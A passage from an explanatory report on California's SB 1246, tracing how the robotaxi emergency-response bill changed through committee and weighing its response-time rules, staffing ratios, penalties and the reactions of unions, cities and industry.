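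The committee papers don't explain why the Legislature dropped the three-violation rule. It would have covered permits from both the DMV and the CPUC and allowed cuts to a company's fleet. The DMV's April regulations made the rule less necessary, because the department can now restrict a fleet without waiting for a third violation.

### Which version each committee described

The dates on the committee papers don't match the versions of the bill they describe. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses put 24 March at the top of its May paper, which includes changes made on 14 May. The Assembly Transportation Committee's June paper is headed "As Amended May 18" but describes a requirement that the DMV set arrival times, which was not in the May version. The July paper gives the date 15 June but includes cuts that the Transportation Committee recommended a week later.

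The most likely explanation is that each heading is one version behind. If so, the main versions date from 24 March, 18 May, 15 June and shortly after the 22 June hearing, followed by the final text, which lawmakers settled by 30 August. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1246* (2026) supports the May date because it records that the bill left committee on 18 May.

The other main requirements changed as follows:

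| Requirement | March | May | Heard on 22 June | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician's arrival | Within 10 minutes | Within 20 minutes, 90% of the time | Maximum times set by DMV regulation | DMV guidelines on reasonable times |
| Remote staff | One for every three cars | One for every five | One for every five | No ratio |
| California driving licence | Remote staff and technicians | Remote staff and technicians | Remote staff and technicians | Remote drivers need a licence valid in California |
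| Override in the vehicle | Emergency steering wheel and brakes | Emergency steering wheel and brakes | A way to disable the car and put it in neutral | Not required |

### Ten minutes, twenty minutes, then a guideline

Opponents told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a technician could not reach every incident in ten minutes. They said some California highways have more than 60 miles between exits and the average Los Angeles commute takes nearly 32 minutes.

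Their highway example appears to be wrong. California numbers its exits by mile, so exits 50 and 78 on Interstate 40 are about 28 miles apart. A technician still couldn't cover that distance in ten minutes. The commute is a weaker comparison, because a company can station technicians close to where its cars operate.

According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, Cortese's May amendments replaced the ten-minute rule with a requirement that companies dispatch technicians immediately and get them to the scene within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time. The 90% threshold allowed for unusually bad traffic, but a company whose vehicles ran mostly on remote highways would still have struggled to meet it. The June version instead required the DMV to set the maximum times by 1 January 2028.

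The Assembly Transportation Committee objected to any maximum response time, saying that traffic is unpredictable. It cited 194,547 police-reported crashes in California in 2023 and the average of 87 hours a year that Los Angeles drivers lose to congestion. These figures are a good argument against a limit that technicians must meet every time, but a weaker one against a target they must meet 90% of the time or a limit that the DMV could adjust for different areas.

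The committee also called it unrealistic to fine a company $1,000 if no technician arrived within five minutes. But the five-minute limit applied only to cars that could still drive, and the company had 30 minutes if somebody had to travel to the car.

Lawmakers had little evidence for choosing a number. The Senate Transportation Committee reported in April that little was known about Waymo's technicians, including how many there were, how quickly they usually arrived and whether Waymo employed them directly. The act requires companies to record response times, which should give the DMV better information, but the DMV must adopt its guidelines by the day the recording requirement takes effect.

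The same objection applies to the 30-minute penalty, although a judge can take traffic into account.

### How many cars can one person supervise?

The March version of the bill set a ratio of one remote worker to three cars, while Waymo used about one to 40. The Senate Transportation Committee found no agreement among researchers on the right ratio. Estimates in studies ranged from two to 12 cars per worker.

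Both transportation committees relied on *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study by Bogg and Birrell in which people monitored simulated driverless vehicles in experiments. Bogg and Birrell separated monitoring the vehicles from intervening or driving them remotely, so the results apply only to supervision.

According to the Assembly committee's summary, people were most aware of what was happening and made the best decisions when they supervised five vehicles, and the best range was five to seven. They could handle brief surges of up to nine before their performance fell significantly or they missed cases that needed action. With only three vehicles, they tended to mistake normal driving for a problem and take control unnecessarily.

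These findings are evidence against the March ratio and fit the May ratio of one to five, but they are a poor reason to have no ratio. The Assembly committee wrote that the research showed higher ratios to be safe, but nine cars is far fewer than 40.

A better argument is that Waymo's assistants do a different job. Waymo says they respond when a car requests advice, rather than passively monitoring its cars. Someone who answers occasional requests can serve many more cars than someone who watches them continuously. The right number of assistants depends on how many requests arrive at once and how long each takes to answer, neither of which the study measured.

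A fixed ratio would still have provided spare staff for an outage. If all 829 Waymo cars that drove in the affected part of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 had been on the road at once, a ratio of one assistant to five cars would have required about 166 assistants for that area alone. Waymo reported about 70 on duty for its whole fleet. Many of the 166 would have had little to do on an ordinary day.

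The Assembly committee gave other reasons for removing the ratio. It argued that the law should not fix a number based on the cars of 2026 because the technology would improve, and that a $5,000 penalty for missing the ratio was too harsh for a new industry. It also wanted to see first how companies complied with the DMV's 30-second limit for answering emergency calls. That limit covers only how quickly someone answers a first responder, while the enacted staffing rule also covers how quickly a stranded car gets advice.

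### Why the California licence went

Until the June hearing, the bill required remote assistants, remote drivers and technicians to be in the United States, hold a California driving licence and join a DMV programme that lets employers monitor their drivers' records.

The rule would have disqualified many, perhaps all, of Waymo's remote assistants. About half worked in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to the Senate Transportation Committee. Because California issues licences only to residents, even the American staff would probably have had to move to the state.

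The Assembly Transportation Committee warned that the US Supreme Court has generally been sceptical of state laws that make residence a condition of employment. It also saw no need for remote assistants to hold a licence, since they don't drive. SEIU California answered that robotaxis replace drivers who work in the United States, so the new jobs should be there too. That argument is more about employment than emergency response. The stronger safety argument was that people overseas might not know California's traffic rules and that distance could delay their messages to the car.

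The committee proposed requiring remote drivers and technicians to hold a licence from any US state, and it dropped the monitoring programme. The enacted rule covers only remote drivers, and Waymo says it has no remote drivers.

### The Highway Patrol's $17 million estimate

Cost helps explain some of the cuts in May. The March version would have required the California Highway Patrol to register firms that supplied technicians, certify the technicians, approve every override system and write training standards. The Senate Appropriations Committee reported on 4 May that the Highway Patrol expected to need 61 more staff, at about $17 million a year.

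Fees from the companies were unlikely to cover all of that. The rest would have come from the Motor Vehicle Account, which pays for much of the work of the Highway Patrol and the DMV. The account was already running a deficit of about $60 million and, according to the Governor's budget summary, could become insolvent as soon as 2028–29.

Ten days later, Cortese's amendments removed the registration and certification scheme and required each contractor to employ at least 50 technicians. Nothing in the papers links the two changes, but the size requirement may have been a cheap substitute for vetting each firm. The committee then estimated the Highway Patrol's annual cost as "likely in the millions".

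Later amendments removed the Highway Patrol's power to approve override systems and gave the training standards to the state's police standards commission.

### Overlap with the DMV's rules

The Assembly Transportation Committee also objected that the bill repeated much of what the DMV had required since April. Companies already had to report immobilized vehicles and driving system failures, and to give police a plan for dealing with their vehicles.

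The June version would have required monthly statistics on how often a person had to take control of a car. The committee thought the DMV's reports of system failures provided much the same information. The two aren't identical, because a remote assistant can help a car that hasn't failed. The enacted version replaces the monthly statistics with the quarterly records.

### Why a city has to sue

The March version let cities and counties "impose" penalties, which the Senate Judiciary Committee doubted they could do without going to court.

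In June, the Assembly Judiciary Committee asked the Transportation Committee to have city attorneys and county counsel enforce the penalty through a court. One sentence in the proposed wording still let those lawyers impose the penalty themselves, but the Legislature corrected this in the final text.

A lawsuit lets the company contest the facts before it owes anything. It would also have made the $1,000 penalty for a five-minute blockage hardly worth pursuing.

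### How the final text answered the July committee

On 1 July the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance questioned the rule that contractors must employ at least 50 technicians. The final text keeps the threshold but also allows the use of towing firms that already work for police or transport agencies. That experience is a more relevant test than the number of technicians a firm employs.

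The committee also thought the definition of a fleetwide failure was too broad. Under the July version, a software fault in three cars in San Diego might have counted. The final definition excludes most such cases by requiring "a substantial number" of affected cars within one local jurisdiction.

The committee had also asked for tidier definitions. The July version defined both a "commercial autonomous vehicle" and an "autonomous passenger service vehicle" but never used the second term. The final text drops both terms and refers to vehicles that operate as commercial vehicles, which leaves it unclear whether the bill covers vehicles giving free rides.

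Some changes made the bill stricter. The Assembly Transportation Committee added the duty to warn cities of a fleetwide failure. The final text also requires companies to acknowledge geofencing messages within two minutes and lets parking and traffic officers request a technician, neither of which appears in the July summary.

The start date of 1 July 2028 was probably also a late change, because none of the committee papers up to July mentions it. The act would normally have taken effect on 1 January 2027, so the later date gives companies another 18 months.

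### The votes

The bill passed three Senate committees by 8 votes to 3, 9 to 3 and 5 to 2. Scott Wiener, who represents San Francisco, was the only Democrat to vote against it in any of them, and the analyses don't record his reasons. The full Senate passed it by 27 votes to 9, on 27 May according to CalMatters.

The Assembly passed the narrower version 65 to 11 on 30 August. The Senate had to vote again because the Assembly had changed the bill, and it accepted the amendments 28 to 7 the next day.

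The Senate vote barely changed, so the cuts were not necessary to win a majority there. They may have mattered more in the Assembly committees and to Newsom, who had vetoed three other autonomous vehicle bills in 2023 and 2024. There is no public record that Newsom asked for these changes.

### What Senate Bill 1315 was

The act and Senate Bill 1315 each added a heading to the Vehicle Code chapter that already contained the state's autonomous vehicle rules. Under the act's last section, SB 1315's heading would have prevailed if that bill had also become law. This clause does not affect the penalties.

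SB 1315 mainly concerned privately owned cars. According to CalMatters' *SB 1315* (2026), the bill would have required carmakers to let drivers switch off driver-assistance systems or self-driving technology where they could previously drive manually. Public lawyers could have sued for up to $25,000 per violation. The bill would also have had the DMV consider adding questions about driver assistance to its licence tests.

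The Senate passed SB 1315 on 18 May, as FastDemocracy's *SB 1315* (2026) records. On 30 August, Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote, and it was still there when the two-year session ended. The clause in SB 1246 therefore has no effect. SB 1246's new rules on technicians and penalties are in Chapter 3 because SB 1315's rules would have formed Chapter 2.

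## Reactions to the law: first responders, unions, cities and the industry

By the summer of 2026, the robotaxi industry had accepted the idea of a penalty for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes. "We understand that. We accept that," Sarah Boot, a lobbyist for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, told legislators on 1 July, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Communications and Conveyance* (2026). The association still opposed SB 1246 unless legislators amended it, and Boot wanted an exception for delays outside a company's control.

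### Firefighters, police, unions and cities

SEIU California, which sponsored the bill, objected to public employees acting as roadside assistance for private companies. Its lobbyist, Matt Lege, told the committee that police, firefighters and parking officers should not have to deal with cars that block traffic because of a glitch. Theresa Rutherford, president of SEIU 1021, the union's Northern California local, made the same complaint after the Assembly vote in the local's *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer*.

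David Green, who leads a Southern California union local, said in a press release from Senator Dave Cortese's office that the bill gave first responders "the authority they need when every second matters". That overstates the act, which lets responders demand a technician but doesn't guarantee that they can move the car themselves.

California Professional Firefighters had wanted the bill to guarantee crews access to vehicles. In an April letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the union welcomed the manual override in the March version. By July its lobbyist, Meagan Subers, acknowledged that the bill would no longer necessarily give crews access to a vehicle, but still called it an important step. Subers said crews worry about stopped cars as well as moving ones, because they can't tell whether a stopped car is switched off or about to drive away.

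The California Police Chiefs Association, the California Association of Highway Patrolmen and Teamsters California also spoke in support on 1 July. The committee allowed them to give only their names, organizations and positions, so the transcript doesn't record their reasons. Two likely reasons are that a Highway Patrol officer had to drive a Waymo car away from the Redwood City grass fire, and that driverless trucks could replace the truck drivers the Teamsters represent.

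Conklin, the transport lobbyist for the League of California Cities, wrote in August that the bill would keep taxpayers from paying to move stalled cars. It does so only indirectly, since a city that wins in court keeps the penalty but can't bill the company under the act for a fire crew's time.

In April the bill's supporters also included the Center for Auto Safety, the National Safety Council and three other safety or consumer groups. None of the five is on the committees' June or July lists of supporters. Their absence may mean they lost interest as the bill shrank, but it is weak evidence, because the July list also omits the Teamsters, who supported the bill in person the same day.

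### The opponents, including Waymo

More than 30 companies and associations opposed the bill. Zoox was among them from April, and Tesla had joined by June. On 1 July Tesla's representative said the company was still reviewing the latest amendments but remained opposed. Business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce and the Bay Area Council also opposed it.

Waymo is not on the committees' lists of opponents, but Camille Wagner, a lobbyist for the company, told the July hearing that its position was "oppose unless amended" for the reasons Boot had given. Waymo's ties to the association date to 2016, when Google helped found it as the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets. Google's self-driving project became Waymo later that year.

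Boot had raised five objections, concerning federal control of vehicle design, local enforcement of DMV permits, the minimum size of technician contractors, the definition of a fleetwide failure, and delays that a company can't control. The final text dropped local enforcement of permits and at least partly met the other four objections. It is unclear whether Waymo or the association then withdrew its opposition.

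Distance was a particular problem for truck developers, including Aurora, Kodiak and Waabi. The opponents' joint letter in April said that technicians might not be able to reach a vehicle on a highway within an hour. That objection was to the March version's ten-minute deadline for technicians, but it also applies to the 30-minute penalty. A truck that breaks down across a remote road during a wildfire could block fire engines for more than 30 minutes even if the company did everything right. The company would then depend on the judge to take the distance into account.

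The United Spinal Association, which represents people with spinal cord injuries and other wheelchair users, was an unusual member of this coalition. The committee papers don't give its own reasons for joining, but the joint letter warned that the bill could limit the "mobility" benefits of driverless vehicles, which matter particularly to people who cannot drive.

### Should the Legislature have waited?

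AB 1777's emergency duties took effect on the day of the July hearing. Josh Hoover, the committee's Republican vice chair, had supported AB 1777 and thought it "a little premature" to add another law before anyone knew how well that one worked. He said San Francisco police and fire officials had recently told another Assembly committee that the companies were cooperating well and that things were improving. The industry association similarly told the Assembly Transportation Committee that its members train first responders and communicate with them daily.

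The libertarian think tank Reason Foundation argued in April for evaluating AB 1777 and the DMV's rules first. Its *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) also objected to rules that prescribe how a company must operate instead of setting a result to achieve. The March version of the bill contained many such rules, including a fixed ratio of remote staff to cars. The foundation suggested measures such as how often cars request help per trip or per mile.

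That criticism applies much less to the enacted penalty, because a company can use a technician, a tow truck or better software to clear the road within the 30-minute limit. The rule that some contractors must employ at least 50 technicians is still open to the foundation's objection, because it regulates a firm's size rather than how quickly the firm clears a road.

Subers replied to Hoover that the firefighters had wanted more from AB 1777 and so had not supported it. Since 2024 they had also found gaps in it, especially for crews facing a car with no manual override. Cortese gave a broader answer in *Senator Dave Cortese Responds to California DMV Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (Office of Senator Dave Cortese, 2026), arguing that regulations were not enough without "enforceable accountability".

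Subers had the better argument on the duty to send a technician, which the 2026 rules lack, but Hoover had the better one on the penalty. Nobody knew how often a car blocked an emergency crew for more than 30 minutes after a request, and the DMV's new reports on stuck cars could have helped legislators choose the limit.

The late start date gives the opponents much of what they wanted. The companies will file reports under the DMV's rules for the eight full quarters before SB 1246 applies, from July 2026 to June 2028. If those reports show that long blockages have almost disappeared, or that 30 minutes is unrealistic in some places, the Legislature can amend the act before anyone pays a penalty.

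### Is 30 minutes too long?

NFPA 1710, the National Fire Protection Association's standard for professional fire departments, allows four minutes of travel time for the first engine to reach a fire and for the first crew with a defibrillator to reach a medical emergency. Departments are supposed to meet these times on at least 90% of calls.

Delays are even more dangerous in a cardiac arrest. The American Heart Association has long estimated that the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10% for every minute without CPR and defibrillation. CPR from a bystander can slow that decline, but if a patient receives neither treatment, the chance of survival becomes very small long before 30 minutes have passed.

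| Measure | Time |
|---|---|
| NFPA 1710 travel time for the first fire engine | 4 minutes, on 90% of calls |
| Cruise's average for clearing a stuck car in 2023 | 14 minutes |
| Technician's arrival under the May version of SB 1246 | 20 minutes, 90% of the time |
| Enacted penalty for blocking an emergency | More than 30 minutes from a request |

The limit makes more sense as the time allowed for getting someone to the car. Some legislators thought even that was too short. Assemblymember Blanca Rubio, a Democrat from the Los Angeles area, told Cortese that everything there is 40 minutes away "even if it's four miles". Cortese answered that a company would not pay simply because its technician took more than half an hour. For the penalty to apply, the car also has to be interfering with first responders.

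Cruise's average suggests that a company can usually clear a car from a dense city within 30 minutes, although Cruise never explained when it started counting. The average doesn't show the worst cases, and a technician is most likely to be late during a disaster, when the roads are full. A shorter limit for cities and a longer one for remote highways would have fit the evidence better than a single limit. The DMV can make that distinction in its guidelines on arrival times, but it can't change the penalty.

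Sending a technician is the wrong remedy for the first few minutes of an emergency. Cortese told the July hearing that the bill's backers had once preferred a simpler rule requiring companies to notify emergency dispatchers immediately when a car got into trouble. Dispatchers could then have sent an ambulance down another street before it reached the stopped car. The cars already report to their own headquarters in real time. Cortese said the two sides had agreed to drop the idea during negotiations.

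Such alerts would have needed careful filtering. During the December 2025 power cut, dispatchers would have received more than two alerts a minute if Waymo had sent one for each of its cars' 1,593 stops, and most would have been about cars that soon drove away by themselves. A live map of stopped cars might have worked better than calls or messages. SB 1246 requires a warning only in a fleetwide failure, so it doesn't require one for a single car stopped outside a fire station.

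### Would $10,000 change what a company does?

The penalty is about 20 times what a human driver pays for failing to give way to an emergency vehicle, but it is small relative to Waymo's business. If the company paid the full $10,000 every day, the cost would be about 20 cents for each of its driverless rides in California.

A more useful comparison is between the penalties and the cost of preventing violations. Keeping one extra technician on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours. Assuming each employee costs the company $100,000 a year, the extra post costs more than $400,000. A company that considered only the penalties would not add the post unless it expected to avoid more than 40 of the largest ones each year. None of the 2023 incidents in San Francisco clearly qualified for a penalty of that size.

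The chance of having to pay also matters, since research on crime generally finds that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. Here that chance is fairly low, because few delays will meet the act's conditions and a city must still decide that the case is worth a lawsuit.

Small penalties can even backfire. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents at those six roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for the extra time. The study was about parents' sense of obligation, so the result may not carry over to a large company. But a robotaxi operator could also come to treat an occasional $10,000 penalty as a business expense.

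SB 1246 makes that somewhat harder than a fixed fine would, because a judge has to consider whether violations are isolated or repeated. A company that paid a small amount for its first violation could pay the maximum for its fifth, though the maximum doesn't increase with repeated violations.

The indirect effects of a lawsuit may do more to change a company's behaviour than the penalties themselves. A case could reveal records that the company keeps confidential, and if a court found that it had repeatedly held up ambulances, the DMV would have a reason to review its permit. Waymo could absorb dozens of penalties more easily than another restriction like November's freeway ban.

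### Hundreds of possible plaintiffs

Nearly all of California's 58 counties and more than 480 cities could in principle sue. The industry warned of a patchwork, and Boot repeated that warning in July, but much of it was aimed at drafts that also let cities and counties enforce the companies' state permits. The enacted law does not give them that power.

The remaining unevenness in enforcement between cities is likely to favour the companies. San Francisco has a large legal office and years of records on robotaxis, while many small cities hire a private law firm as their city attorney and pay it by the hour. A blocked ambulance might therefore lead to a lawsuit in San Francisco but only a complaint in a nearby suburb. Neighbouring cities could share the cost of lawyers, but each would still need its own incident to sue over.

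### Jobs as well as safety

Steven Greenhut of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called SB 1246 a union-backed attempt to slow the technology down. In *Robotaxis*, he cited news reports that union members and ride-hailing drivers had rallied outside San Francisco's hearing on the power cut and had raised concerns about job losses as well as safety. He was writing in the spring about a version of the bill that required one remote worker for every three cars.

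The unions had an interest in jobs, and SEIU openly wanted the new ones to be in the United States. But the Legislature removed most of the provisions that would have achieved this, and Waymo can keep its remote assistants in the Philippines.

Two of the surviving rules, the minimum size for some technician contractors and the requirement that remote drivers be in the United States, still look partly like labour policy. Lege defended the location rule as a way to reduce the delay in the driver's connection to the car, which is a real concern when someone is steering at freeway speed. But distance is only one cause of delay, and a direct limit on signal delay would have dealt with the safety problem wherever the driver was.

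Neither rule has much to do with the $10,000 penalty, which won't save taxi drivers' jobs because a company can avoid it without hiring any drivers. Police and firefighters, who were not competing with robotaxis for work, also supported the penalty. SEIU's interest in employment is a good reason to examine its evidence closely, but the December dispatch records showing an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late came from the city.

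### Does a good crash record count?

Greenhut also argued that robotaxis are much safer than human drivers, so laws that slow their spread could lead to more deaths. The evidence came from a 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re, which compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving with those for human drivers. Waymo had nine claims for property damage, 88% fewer than the roughly 75 expected for human drivers over the same distance, and two for injuries, 92% fewer than the roughly 25 expected.

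The difference is large, but two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate. The study is also old. By late 2025, Waymo's commercial service had driven more than twice that distance in California alone, and the company has since expanded to many more cities.

More recent federal figures are harder to interpret because they are raw counts for the whole industry, and don't show who was at fault or how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Companies had reported 218 injury crashes since 2021, of which 183 involved minor injuries and seven involved serious ones, according to the Assembly Transportation Committee. California had 1,352 reported crashes of all kinds, compared with 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, but it has also had a lot of robotaxi traffic.

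The committee also cited research in which 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. Human drivers may have been following too closely, or the automated cars may have braked unexpectedly, but the percentage alone doesn't show which contributed more.

None of these figures measures the harm that SB 1246 addresses. If a patient dies because a stationary robotaxi delayed the ambulance, the car has not crashed and its insurer may never receive a claim. A fleet could therefore prevent hundreds of injuries and still need a rule about getting out of the way. Its safety record is a good reason to let it operate, but does not account for delays such as the 45 minutes a technician took.

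Greenhut predicted that the bill would "only slow the development" of the technology. That was plausible for the March version, which would have required a company to hire far more remote staff as its fleet grew. The penalty seems unlikely to have that effect, because it would cost Waymo 20 cents a ride even if the company paid it every day. The wider duties to keep technicians and remote staff available will cost more, particularly for a small company entering the market, but nobody has published a reliable estimate.

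### From October to December 2026

Newsom's reasons for signing the bill are unclear, but three earlier vetoes offer some clues. In 2023 he rejected a bill on heavy driverless trucks because existing law already gave the state enough authority. In 2024 he vetoed a similar bill after its backers declined his office's amendments, and another bill because the DMV couldn't meet its timetable. Cortese, by contrast, accepted many committee amendments to SB 1246, and the final version gives the DMV nearly two years to write its guidelines.

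The San Francisco County Transportation Authority welcomed the law. It wrote on 6 October that the law "holds autonomous vehicle companies accountable" for interfering with emergency response, and planned to brief its board in November. Its summary listed "remote vehicle shutdown or movement by emergency officials" among the things companies must make possible. Under the act, the company's remote staff will shut down or move the vehicle on an official's instructions, though a firefighter could read the summary to mean that crews will control it themselves. This rule applies only to commercial vehicles without manual controls.

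Some local officials still wanted more. In November, officials in San Diego renewed their call for local control. Cortese had some sympathy with that demand; he had told the July hearing it was "unfortunate" that cities lacked such control.

Firefighters still have no guaranteed way to move a robotaxi by hand. It is unclear whether their union will ask the Legislature for an override again. If it does, Zoox will have a stronger objection than it had in the spring because of its federal exemption. An override that only released the brakes and let a crew push the vehicle might be easier to defend than the emergency steering wheel in the March version. Cortese, who in July described the regulation of driverless cars as "an iterative process", expects further legislation either way.
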